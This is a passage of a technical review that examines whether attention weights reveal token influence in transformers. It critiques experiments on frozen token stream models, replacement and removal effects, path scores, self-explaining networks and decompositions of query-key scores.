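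Attention easily produces such cases because the softmax reassigns a removed token's weight to the remaining tokens. Suppose a review contains "dull" twice, each with a weight of 0.49 and a value of 3, and a full stop with a weight of 0.02 and a value of 0.

| Change in a single attention step | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.94 |
| Mask one "dull" | 2.88 |
| Mask both | 0 |
| Replace one "dull" with a word of value −3 and the same weight | 0 |

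Masking one "dull" lowers the output by only 0.06, although that word contributed 1.47, half of the total. The 1.47 is still correct for the original run. The small change shows only that the other "dull" could make up for most of the loss. Replacing the word reveals the influence that masking missed, because the new word keeps the old word's share of the weight and its contribution has the opposite sign.

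Serrano and Smith may have encountered the same problem in real classifiers. From each document, they removed the item, usually a sentence, with the largest attention weight, and the classifier's decision stayed the same in more than 84% of cases on all four of their datasets. They suggest that this is partly because the evidence was spread over several sentences. A question about sport may contain a few sentences that mention sport, any one of which is enough to classify it. In such a document, an unchanged decision does not show whether the classifier used the removed sentence.

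A backup may also become active only when the original cause is absent. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. Mueller describes attention heads that take over when researchers disable another head. Testing heads one at a time identifies the head that produced the effect but misses the backup, which has no effect until the other head is disabled.

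It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Mueller writes that researchers had found backups of this kind in large language models, but had not yet found parts that were active at the same time and each sufficient alone. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing any of them makes at least some difference. However, this applies to the internal parts of a model, whereas texts often contain the same information twice.

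A cause can also change an intermediate step that the outcome depends on without changing the outcome. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without any boulder. Similarly, a word might move attention weight from one "dull" to the other without changing the output. Showing that a token changed some attention weights therefore does not show that it changed the prediction.

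One remedy is to remove tokens in groups. Testing all groups is impossible for most texts, since even 20 tokens form more than a million combinations. Mueller suggests building up groups one part at a time, always adding the part that makes the largest difference. This can fail when two tokens matter only together, because neither makes a large difference alone. Mueller also recommends both removing a part where it is active and activating it where it is not. For "dull", that would mean deleting one occurrence from a review that has two and adding the word to a review that has none.

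## What experiments have measured

If attention weights show influence in a model with fixed values, replacing or removing the tokens with the largest weights should change the output most. Kerce and Fox ran several experiments on their two-stream models but did not test this. Other researchers have tested it in ordinary transformers, where the values are mixed, so their results are only indirect evidence about fixed values.

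### Which noun a pronoun attends to

In the paper on stream independence, Kerce and Fox tested whether attention heads find the noun that a pronoun refers to. They used 13 short prompts containing 29 cases, such as "The dogs and the cat ran. They stopped." For each head, they counted how often the pronoun's largest attention weight was on the correct noun.

The best head in the Late Fusion Architecture, which has a frozen token stream and keeps its heads separate, did this in 48.3% of cases. The best head in the standard transformer did so in 46.9%. The difference is less than one case out of 29, and each figure comes from the best of 36 heads, so the results don't show that either model is better at the task.

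Kerce and Fox attach more importance to where the successful heads are. In the Late Fusion Architecture, the five heads that gave the correct noun the most attention are all in the fourth and fifth of the six layers, while the standard model's best heads are more spread out. They also report that the heads in the same five places in the standard model were right only 9% of the time on average. This comparison means little, because heads within a layer have no natural order, so a head in one model has no particular counterpart in the same place in a separately trained model.

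Kerce and Fox then swapped the nouns in sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and looked for heads that favoured the same noun in both orders. For each of three sentence pairs, the Late Fusion Architecture had between three and six such heads and the standard model had one. They report this as an average stability of 42% against 19%. These percentages are hard to compare because six stable heads count as 50% in the Late Fusion Architecture and one counts as 25% in the standard model, although both models have 36 heads.

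The test suggests that some heads' attention weights depend on the meaning of a sentence and not only on its word order. It doesn't show whether the large weight on "key" affected the predicted next word, because when Kerce and Fox swapped the nouns, they recorded only how the weights changed and did not examine the models' predictions.

### Switching off position-sensitive heads

In another experiment, Kerce and Fox selected heads whose weights depend strongly on word order. Each head's average weight on the correct noun differed by more than 0.075 depending on whether that noun came first or last. Kerce and Fox set the outputs of these heads to zero and ran the models on 58 prompts that each mention a tool and a container.

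The experiment measured the damage with a semantic preference score, which is the pronoun's attention weight on the tool minus its weight on the container, averaged over the prompts. The change is reported as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Frozen token stream | Separate heads | Split feed-forward networks | Heads switched off | Cohen's d |
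|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion Architecture | Yes | Yes | No | 7 | −0.158 |
| Standard transformer | No | No | No | 3 | −0.298 |
| Channel-Factored Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | −0.672 |

The scores do not support Kerce and Fox's conclusion from the small d that the Late Fusion Architecture handles position and meaning through separate mechanisms, so that one can remove the first with little harm to the second. The intervention cut the Late Fusion Architecture's score by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. It cut the Channel-Factored Model's score by 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068, which is still higher than the Late Fusion Architecture's score before the intervention. The Late Fusion Architecture's d is small because its scores vary widely. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.032, more than five times the average score before the intervention.

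A further problem is that the experiment did not remove position tracking alone in either model. The main example of a head that tracks meaning regardless of position is one in the Late Fusion Architecture that attends from "it" to "key" in both word orders. Its weight differs by 0.23 between the two positions in Kerce and Fox's heat map, so it must be one of the seven heads they switched off. In the standard model, the head with the best result on the pronoun test is also above the threshold for switching heads off.

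Kerce and Fox also ran a milder version of the test, switching off only the most position-sensitive head, and its results fit their interpretation better. The score rose by about 0.002 in the Late Fusion Architecture and fell by about 0.008 in the standard model.

The frozen token stream alone can't explain the differences, because the Channel-Factored Model has one too and its d was the largest. (The abstract attributes the −0.672 to "entangled baselines", which a reader could easily take to mean ordinary transformers.) Isolating the effect of fixed values would require comparing the standard transformer with a model that has a frozen token stream but ordinary heads. Kerce and Fox trained such a model but left it out of this comparison. They mention that it developed no specialised heads, and conclude that a frozen stream is not enough by itself.

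The main limitation for the question of influence is that the semantic preference score consists of attention weights, so it can't show whether those weights match effects on the output. It does provide some evidence of routing, though. Switching off a head leaves the tokens and the fixed values unchanged, so the weights of later heads can change only through their queries and keys. If Kerce and Fox calculated the score from the weights after the intervention, the fall in the score means that what some heads write to the context stream affects where later heads attend.

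### Sharpening the weights

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox took models with a frozen token stream and, without retraining them, multiplied the attention scores by up to 16 before the softmax. This made attention almost all-or-nothing. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0.5, for example, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Multiplying both scores by 16 changes the weights to 0.9997 and 0.0003.

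At the strongest setting, the loss rose by 16% to 27%, depending on how the model lets its heads exchange information. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity rose by 35% to 67%. Kerce and Fox consider this increase moderate because they would expect a model that relied on blending several tokens to fail completely.

This experiment is more informative about influence than the one with the semantic preference score, because it changes the weights and measures the output. It suggests that much of the models' performance depends on which token has the largest weight, and less of it on the exact shares. If so, a weight of 0.62 is hard to read as a degree of influence, because the model still works fairly well when that weight is close to 1.

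The test provides little evidence about individual tokens because it changes every weight in every layer at once. From the second layer on, the altered context stream also changes the queries and keys, so a head may select a different token than before. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary single-stream transformer, so it can't show whether the frozen stream affects the result.

### Removing a whole stream

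Based on the losses given earlier, zeroing the whole token stream raises the loss by 36%, and zeroing the whole context stream raises it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this to confirm that the token stream carries the essential information and the context stream refines it.

Both figures come from the default mode, in which attention writes to the token stream. Zeroing that stream removes the original tokens and everything attention has brought in from other positions, so the 36% does not measure the importance of either one alone.

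We also can't apply the 9.5% to a model with a frozen token stream, where attention writes to the context stream. Zeroing the context stream in that model would probably do much more damage, because it would erase everything gathered from other tokens and leave the model to predict the next word from the current token alone.

In their two papers, Kerce and Fox do not compare the attention weights with the change in output from replacing or removing an input token. Their statement that the weights directly reveal influence is based on the architecture, not on a measurement.

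### Learning which heads predict removal effects

For ordinary transformers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked whether attention weights can predict how removing part of a text affects a model's answer. Since plain averages over all heads had proved unreliable, they gave each head h its own coefficient θₕ:

score of token k = Σ (over heads) θₕ × weight of head h on token k

The weights come from the positions at which the model writes its answer. To find the coefficients, the experiment used 2,000 training examples and masked each example's tokens 32 times, giving each token a 50% chance of being masked in all layers. It measured how the probability of the original answer changed each time, and the coefficients were chosen to best predict these changes. This fitting takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new text afterwards takes less time than a single run.

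Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores by removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measuring how much less probable the answer became. They also removed random sets of pieces and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. The tasks included summarising news articles and answering questions about documents, and the models had about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

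By both measures, the learned scores beat average attention and a gradient method. They did about as well as methods that test dozens of removals for every new text. Average attention did especially poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini.

In one example, that model had to find the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended to the three distances that appeared in the model's answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging across heads gives all three the same importance.

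Attention weights contain information about removal effects, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to measure such effects to find out which heads provide it. The answer also varied between models; the heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly in the other two models.

A score of this kind can still miss tokens that act through the keys of other positions. In the A B C D A example, the last position gives the first A and C the same weights, 0 in layer 1 and 0.0066 in layer 2, so the two tokens get the same score whatever the coefficients are. Yet masking the first A in both layers lowers the weight on B from 0.974 to 0.25, while masking C hardly affects it. The problem is smaller when the pieces of text are whole sentences, because a token and the neighbour whose key it changes will often be in the same sentence. Cohen-Wang and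 colleagues tested both single tokens and sentences.

### Comparing attention with replacement effects

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) made the comparison that is missing for fixed-value models, using four language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Most prompts contained artificial records such as "river: M" and asked for the letter paired with a word. Another 128 asked questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer was a single word from the paragraph.

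One experiment replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, with a random token of the same kind, such as another letter or another word from the same category. It measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed, regardless of direction. It tested each token with two different substitutes to see how much the result depended on the choice. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, so even the measured effect of one replacement imperfectly predicts the effect of another.

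Their own score treats the attention maps as an electrical network. It first averages the weights over all heads in a layer. The connection from position j to position i then has the conductance

c = ½ (average weight of i on j + 1 if i and j are the same position, otherwise 0)

and the resistance 1/c. The 1 represents the running state, which each position carries forward from layer to layer. A path from a token to the answer position crosses one connection per layer, and its total resistance is the sum of the resistances along the way. The token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its best path. One weak link is enough to make a path poor, since an average weight of 0.02 between two positions adds a resistance of 100.

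Jin and colleagues compared this score with several others on nine datasets. The table shows the range of each score's average rank correlations with the replacement effects. The ranges for the strongest single weight and for attention rollout are calculated from the differences that Jin and colleagues report.

| Score | Correlation with replacement effects |
|---|---|
| Best path through all layers | 0.52 to 0.68 |
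| Strongest single weight from the answer position | About 0.38 to 0.60 |
| Product of the maps of all layers (attention rollout) | About 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Closeness to the answer | −0.19 to 0.12 |

Attention rollout did poorly because it adds up every path, and early tokens have far more of them. In a model with 28 layers, 28 paths lead to the answer position from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10²⁷ lead there from a token 100 positions back. A related method, attention flow, ranked the tokens in exact order of position, from first to last, in 383 of 384 prompts for one family of models, regardless of what the text was about.

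These results are the best support so far for reading influence from attention maps, provided one combines the layers suitably. Jin and colleagues specified their comparisons with rollout, flow and distance before measuring the effects, and their score won all 27. They hypothesize that it succeeded because content travels through a few strong connections.

Much of the path score's correlation with the effects comes from telling relevant records apart from irrelevant ones. On the artificial tasks, a label marking the tokens of the relevant records correlated with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70. Among the remaining tokens, the path score correlated with the effects at only 0.19 to 0.33, although those effects were small and noisy. When Jin and colleagues took the direction of the effects into account, the correlation for all tokens was 0.29 to 0.47.

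The tasks also suit attention maps unusually well, because the answer is a word or letter that the model can copy from the prompt. The best path from the token that holds the answer to the answer position was a single step in 94% to 100% of prompts. A model with a frozen token stream could copy in the same way, and the contribution formula would describe that step exactly. The word "river" in "river: M" instead determines which letter the model should copy. With a frozen token stream, it could guide later attention only through queries and keys. The overall correlations combine both kinds of words, so they don't show how well the maps capture each.

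Adjusting the attention weights for the lengths of the value vectors made little difference on the artificial tasks and slightly lowered the correlation on Wikipedia text. Multiplying each input by its gradient, another alternative to plain weights, gave correlations of only 0.18 to 0.33 on the artificial tasks, perhaps partly because gradients are weak in heads that attend almost entirely to one token.

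### Masking attention in a reasoning trace

For reasoning traces, Wei and colleagues used a shortcut that masks a step in one attention layer and ignores the resulting changes in later keys and values. They tried to improve its rankings by training the few layers that turn the changed attention output into a prediction, with the effects of actually removing steps as the target.

The training helped in only one of four models, raising the score from 87 to 111, compared with 217 for real removal. The score fell slightly in the other three. Training could have corrected errors in the few layers that follow the masked attention, but it could not easily restore information missing from the attention output, such as how the keys of later steps would have changed. The result fits the idea that this missing information matters, but it is weak evidence because Wei and colleagues trained on only eight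 reasoning traces.

### Blocking what a head reads

Attention weights and causal effects agreed closely in one study of individual heads. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) examined how the language model Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists 5,651 codes, and the model reasons in writing before it answers. Sometimes it has to choose between similar codes, for example when it writes N18.9 after mentioning N18.1.

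At the character where two such codes differ, one of the model's 1,600 heads gave 33% of its attention to the earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. Saha Roy measured the head's effect on the choice by replacing its output with the average of that output over the document. Separately, preventing the head from attending to the earlier mentions removed its entire effect. A second head attended to the section of the code list from which the model was about to choose, and blocking that section removed 70% of its effect. For both heads, blocking comparable positions elsewhere removed none of the effect.

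The large weights were therefore on the positions these heads depended on. But Saha Roy writes that attention patterns "only suggest roles" and tests each role by intervention.

Blocking a head's attention tests what happens after the model has computed its queries and keys, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to those positions. It also measures the effect of one head, not the effect of a token on the whole model. Saha Roy also edited the earlier mention of the similar code out of the reasoning. This weakened the model's preference for the code it had chosen, but there was no detectable difference between replacing the mention with a filler and replacing it with another code. The head clearly depended on those positions, but whether the identity of the code mattered remains open, because the edit may simply have disrupted the text.

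### The missing test

These methods could be combined to test the claim about fixed values directly. The test requires two models of similar size trained on the same text, one with a frozen token stream and ordinary heads, and the other a standard transformer. Kerce and Fox have already trained such a pair.

The texts should include ordinary stories as well as sentences with words likely to steer attention, such as negations, selector words and repeated names. The models should also be able to handle the texts. Jin and colleagues used a task only if the model answered at least 80% of a separate set of prompts correctly.

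Researchers would then replace each token in turn, using at least two substitutes of the same kind. They could measure the outcome as the difference between the logits of the original next word and a fixed alternative. The agreement between the substitutes' effects would show how accurately any score could be expected to predict them.

For each replacement, they would record the attention weights of all heads and exchange them between the two texts:

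| Run | Token | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Computed by the model |
| 2 | Replacement | Computed by the model |
| 3 | Replacement | Imposed from run 1 |
| 4 | Original | Imposed from run 2 |

The difference between runs 1 and 2 is the replacement effect. Run 3 shows how much of it remains when the weights stay the same, and run 4 shows the routing effect. Any difference between the replacement effect and the sum of the effects from runs 3 and 4 is the interaction. In a further experiment, Saha Roy copied a head's whole output from one text to another. This method can't separate the effects, because the output already combines weights and values.

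If the token stream is frozen and carries no word order, the values in run 3 differ from those in run 1 only at the replaced token. In the standard transformer, values at other positions change too, so comparing the two models would show how much the fixed values help. The feed-forward networks also respond to the exchange, so they need separate treatment. One solution is to do the exchange twice, once letting them respond and once imposing their outputs from run 1. The token at the reading position also needs a separate analysis, because its embedding reaches the prediction without passing through attention.

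The next step would be to calculate how well different scores predict the replacement effects within each text. These scores should include the average weight, the strongest weight, the contribution to the logits and the best path through all layers. Researchers should report the results separately for words that supply content and words that steer attention. Otherwise, a score could do well just by separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones. They could repeat the comparison for removal effects, measured by masking each token in all layers.

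If Kerce and Fox are right, the weights should predict the effects much better in the frozen model than in the standard one, and routing effects should be small. Large routing effects from tokens with small weights would count against their claim.

The test would not need much computing power. A text of 200 tokens, with two substitutes for each, would take 1,201 runs. Jin and colleagues ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters once for every token in a Wikipedia prompt, which took 4.4 seconds per prompt, and the frozen model is about 80 times smaller.

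## Ways to account for the weights as well as the values

With fixed values, context affects attention only through the weights. Designers can remove context from the weights too, or train the model so that its weights change only slowly. Researchers can also leave the weights as they are and trace the scores that produce them to individual tokens.

### Taking the context out of the weights

The simplest option is to give every token the same weight. The word2vec model, for example, learns word embeddings by predicting a missing word from the n words around it. The version that Hewitt and colleagues discuss averages the embeddings of those words and multiplies the average by a matrix U:

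logits = U × (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ

They point out that this is a Backpack with one sense vector per word and all weights equal to 1/n.

Replacing word k changes the logits by exactly U(v′ₖ − vₖ)/n. There is no routing effect, because the weights cannot change. The weight now has a clear causal meaning, because it is the fraction of a change in a word's value that reaches the sum. But this fraction is 1/n for every word, so a heat map of the weights would be a single colour, and all differences in influence come from the values.

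A model with constant weights is a generalized additive model, which transforms each input separately, adds up the results and applies a final function such as softmax. Hewitt and colleagues note that Backpacks also add up separate representations of the inputs but are not additive models, because each weight depends on all the words. They expect models without context-dependent weights to be too weak for language modelling, and they know of no additive neural network built for it.

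Negation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an additive model gives "really good" a logit of 2 for a positive verdict and "really bad" a logit of −2. "Really" adds the same amount to both, so "good" must add 4 more than "bad". "Not good" then also scores 4 higher than "not bad", whatever "not" adds, so no choice of values that fits the first two phrases can rank "not bad" above "not good".

A less drastic option is to keep queries and keys but compute them only from each position's own token and place in the text. Replacing token k, if it isn't the reading position, then changes only its own score. The other tokens keep their proportions, so the weighted average of their values, r, stays the same. The output before and after the replacement is

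o = aₖvₖ + (1 − aₖ)r

o′ = a′ₖv′ₖ + (1 − a′ₖ)r

In "Dull film.", the exponentials of the scores were 7, 2 and 1, and the values were 3, −2 and 1, so r is −1. If "great" replaces "dull", with a value of −3 and a score whose exponential is 3, its weight is 3/6 = 0.5, and the output falls from 1.8 to −2. "Film" and the full stop split the remaining weight in the same 2 to 1 ratio as before, though with contextual keys that ratio could also change.

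So we can calculate the effect of any such replacement without rerunning the attention step, but only if we know the new token's score and value, not just the old weight.

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, built a model small enough to inspect in full. It has one layer, one head and two-dimensional embeddings, and it takes up to eight tokens from a vocabulary of eleven numbers and a plus sign. After each plus sign, it has to output the most recent even number. The 12 tokens and 8 positions allow only 96 input vectors, so about 4,000 attention scores cover every possible input. The model learned the rule almost without error. In a plot of all the queries and keys, the plus sign's queries lie close to the keys of even numbers and far from the keys of odd numbers.

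The task also shows the limits of reading the weights. After "5 3 8 7 +", the answer is 8. If attention picks out the relevant number, 7 gets little weight. But replacing 7 with 4 changes the answer to 4.

The main drawback of context-free queries and keys is that a head cannot select a token based on what came before it, which rules out induction heads. Adding layers to a model with a frozen token stream would not help much, because every layer would compare the same embeddings. Heads in later layers would therefore act like additional heads in the first layer.

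### Making the weights change slowly

Instead of removing the context, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, limited how quickly the weights can change. In its basic form, their model computes

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

where the hᵢ are features that a person can understand and the θᵢ are coefficients from a neural network that reads the whole input. Attention with fixed values has the same form, with the weights as θ and the values as h. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

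Their constraint is a stability condition. For every input x₀ there must be a distance δ and a number L such that, for all inputs x closer to x₀ than δ,

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The coefficients may change, but only in proportion to the features. L can be large, however, so this condition alone does not make the coefficients a good approximation of the gradient. To achieve that, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty during training:

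penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output and J contains the derivatives of the features. By the product rule, the subtraction leaves Σᵢ hᵢ ∂θᵢ/∂x, the part of the gradient that comes from changing coefficients. For attention with fixed values, this is the routing term. For small changes, a model with a penalty close to zero behaves like a linear model with constant weights.

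In the experiments, this reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting. On other data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although a moderate penalty often improved accuracy. The coefficients were also much more stable than explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP, which analyse a model from outside.

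Their test of whether the coefficients reflect true importance is less convincing here. It removes a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This measures the feature's contribution but cannot detect an effect that passes through the other coefficients.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found a different weakness. They slightly altered an image of a 9 so that its features resembled those of a 2, but the network still recognised a 9 and the coefficients hardly changed. They also attacked a related model whose coefficients are constant, and which therefore fully satisfies the stability condition, and again changed the explanation without changing the prediction. The usual measure of stability does not detect this because it divides the change in the coefficients by the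 change in the features, so a large change in the features lowers the result.

Fixed values prevent this attack because the features come from a lookup table and change only when a token changes. In such a model, the instability is in the weights instead, where the stability condition is difficult to apply to discrete tokens.

Taken literally, the condition does not constrain a model that reads tokens. Different tokens have embeddings some distance apart. If δ is smaller than the shortest such distance, no other text lies within δ of x₀, so any weights satisfy the condition.

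Applying the penalty to the embeddings, as if they could vary continuously, may not make the model less dependent on single tokens. As the A B C D A example showed, sharp attention shrinks the routing term without shrinking the effect of replacing a token, so training could reduce the penalty just by sharpening the attention.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a global version of the condition, which applies to all pairs of inputs. This version would restrict a language model, but by limiting changes in the weights that the model needs. In the text "warm red blue ?", replacing "warm" with "cold" has to move a weight of 0.93 from "red" to "blue". If the embeddings of "warm" and "cold" are a distance of 1 apart, L must be at least 1.3. With L = 0.1, the output could change by only 0.14 instead of the required 1.86. If "warm" and "cold" had identical values, the condition would forbid any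 change in the weights.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that the continuous measure may not suit discrete inputs, and suggest comparing each input with similar ones in the data. Whether stability between such neighbours is desirable depends on the task. In one of their examples, the records of two defendants differ only in whether they are African American, and the penalty made the explanations for the two more alike, which a reader may well want. But two texts that differ only in "warm" and "cold" are also neighbours, and a model that treats them alike has failed the task.

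### Expanding a score into pairs of tokens

The remaining approach is to let the weights depend on context and try to explain the scores. A frozen token stream makes this easier, because everything attention writes to the context stream is a weighted sum of fixed values.

Consider a two-layer model with one head per layer. In layer 1 the context stream is empty, so each score compares just two token embeddings. After layer 1, the state at position i is

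xᵢ = tᵢ + Σₘ aᵢₘ vₘ + fᵢ

where the aᵢₘ are the layer-1 weights and fᵢ is the feed-forward output. Let ⟨x, y⟩ stand for x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ, which measures how well x as a query matches y as a key in layer 2. The model normalises each state before computing queries and keys. If we hold the standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ at the values they had in the run, normalisation only multiplies the score by a constant, gᵢⱼ = 1/(σᵢσⱼ√d). (The centring and the learned scaling factors can go into W_Q and W_K, and the formula omits constant offsets.) Multiplying out gives the layer-2 score:

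sᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ [⟨tᵢ, tⱼ⟩ + Σₙ aⱼₙ⟨tᵢ, vₙ⟩ + Σₘ aᵢₘ⟨vₘ, tⱼ⟩ + ΣₘΣₙ aᵢₘaⱼₙ⟨vₘ, vₙ⟩] + Rᵢⱼ

Rᵢⱼ contains every product that involves fᵢ or fⱼ. Everything else is a sum over pairs of tokens.

| Part of the score | Tokens it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨tᵢ, tⱼ⟩ | The reading token and the token it reads | A score without context |
| Σₙ aⱼₙ⟨tᵢ, vₙ⟩ | The reading token and the tokens copied to position j | The last A and the A before B |
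| Σₘ aᵢₘ⟨vₘ, tⱼ⟩ | The tokens copied to position i and the token it reads | "Warm" and "red" |
| ΣₘΣₙ aᵢₘaⱼₙ⟨vₘ, vₙ⟩ | Tokens copied to each of the two positions | Two positions that follow the same word |

The expansion can distinguish models whose heat maps are identical. Three models discussed earlier had the same map for A B C D A and gave B a score of 5, but they computed that score differently. In the expansion, the first model has a 5 for the pair of the last A and the first A. The second has a 5 for the pair of the last A and B. The third has an 8 for the last A and B, and a −3 for the last A and the first A.

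The expansion also stays manageable in deeper models. In an ordinary transformer, a copied vector may contain earlier copies, so the number of routes between two tokens grows exponentially with depth. With a frozen token stream, every copy comes directly from an embedding, so a third layer or additional heads add more sums of the same kind instead of longer chains. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox normalise each head's block of numbers separately, so each position in their model has one standard deviation per block.

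The expansion describes the scores of one run exactly, but it doesn't fully predict what happens when a token changes. Replacing a token may change the layer-1 weights, which we can recalculate from the pair comparisons in layer 1. It may also change the standard deviations. In "warm red blue ?", "red" has a score of 4 and a weight of 0.948. If replacing a token doubled the standard deviation at the question mark, the score would fall to 2 and the weight to 0.711, even if every pair matched as well as before.

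The feed-forward remainder Rᵢⱼ is a more serious gap, because we cannot divide feed-forward output among the tokens. A designer could remove the remainder by storing feed-forward output in a third stream that queries and keys do not read. The feed-forward networks would then no longer affect the attention weights, which would probably make the model worse.

Softmax computes each weight from all the scores for a reading position, so even a complete account of one score does not explain its weight. For example, a pair that adds 3 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. To explain why "red" got more weight than "blue", we need to expand both scores.

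### From frozen patterns to explained scores

Research on ordinary transformers has also moved from holding the attention weights fixed to explaining the scores. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) represents a language model's computation as a graph of features, such as "this word is a name", and their effects on one another. It makes these effects linear by holding the attention weights and normalisation fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention weights took the values they did.

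In one case, the model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph gave "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word acts mainly by changing attention weights, which the graph leaves out. For many other prompts, they found the graphs "essentially useless" for the same reason. Researchers still freeze the attention weights because it keeps the calculation simple. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this too, noting that the direct effects are then exact but do not include the features' effects on attention.

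Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap in July 2025. They wrote each vector in the running state as a sum of features plus an error, then multiplied out the score as in the expansion above. This gives a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, plus terms for the bias and the error. They too treat normalisation as linear.

In one prompt, Kamath and colleagues asked what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The earlier graph showed only that "B" came from the token "B". The scores showed that certain heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature. When the researchers weakened this feature at option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when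 it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

These interventions support the explanations, but they also show how widely the computation is distributed across heads. To change the model's answer in the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. The method also doesn't automatically find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

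A successor from May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), traced an attention score back to a word that a heat map would not have revealed. In one head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair that contributed most to the score combined an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature to "a" after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", the weight fell to 0.08, and the median weight for the other African countries was 0.27. Replacing the country tests the query side, but the evidence for the link to "chikumbuso" comes from tracing the features.

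A frozen token stream could make such a case harder to explain in one respect, because attention could copy only the embeddings of "chikumbuso" to "a", not the result of recognising the name as Zambian. If the feed-forward network at "a" then recognised the name, the network's effect on the score would be part of the remainder.

Explanations of single scores may also fail to generalise. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs of features in individual examples suggested that the head would do this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

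The number of pairs is another cost. With about a hundred active features per position, as Ameisen and colleagues report, a single score has around 10,000 pairs. Researchers have tried several ways of reducing the work:

- Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, translate a head's query and key matrices into one table of vocabulary pairs that applies to all texts. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion entries, of which they inspect the largest. They ignore normalisation and biases, and the translation is approximate. With a frozen token stream, the entries for pairs of embeddings would need no translation.
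- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a few directions in which queries and keys match, instead of listing all pairs of features.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of scores that need explaining. After additional training for sparse attention, a model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the measured effects.

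### Dividing a pair between two tokens

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) goes beyond a list of pairs to identify the influential tokens in ordinary transformers. Its method, UNPACK, starts from the predicted word and passes credit backwards through the layers, including the feed-forward networks, until all of it is assigned to input tokens. UNPACK needs only one run of the model.

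Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". In GPT-2, "Alice" received the most credit in 97% of 100 prompts. A method that only detects copying could achieve this too, so they also compared the two mentions of "Bob". Earlier research had shown that the second mention triggers heads that suppress the name. UNPACK gave strong credit to the first mention and removed credit from the second, and this pattern did not appear in prompts with three different names. The pattern also appeared in five other models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

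The division of credit still depends on convention. One version of UNPACK treats the query as given and traces the score only through the key. Another gives a third of the credit each to the query, the key and the value. Nothing in the model's computation determines which division is right, because a score is a product and is zero if either factor is zero. With a frozen token stream, the value belongs to a single token, so it needs no such rule. But in A B C D A, the score of 5 for B still depends jointly on the last A and the first A. Tracing only through the key gives all of it to the first A, while an equal split gives each 2.5.
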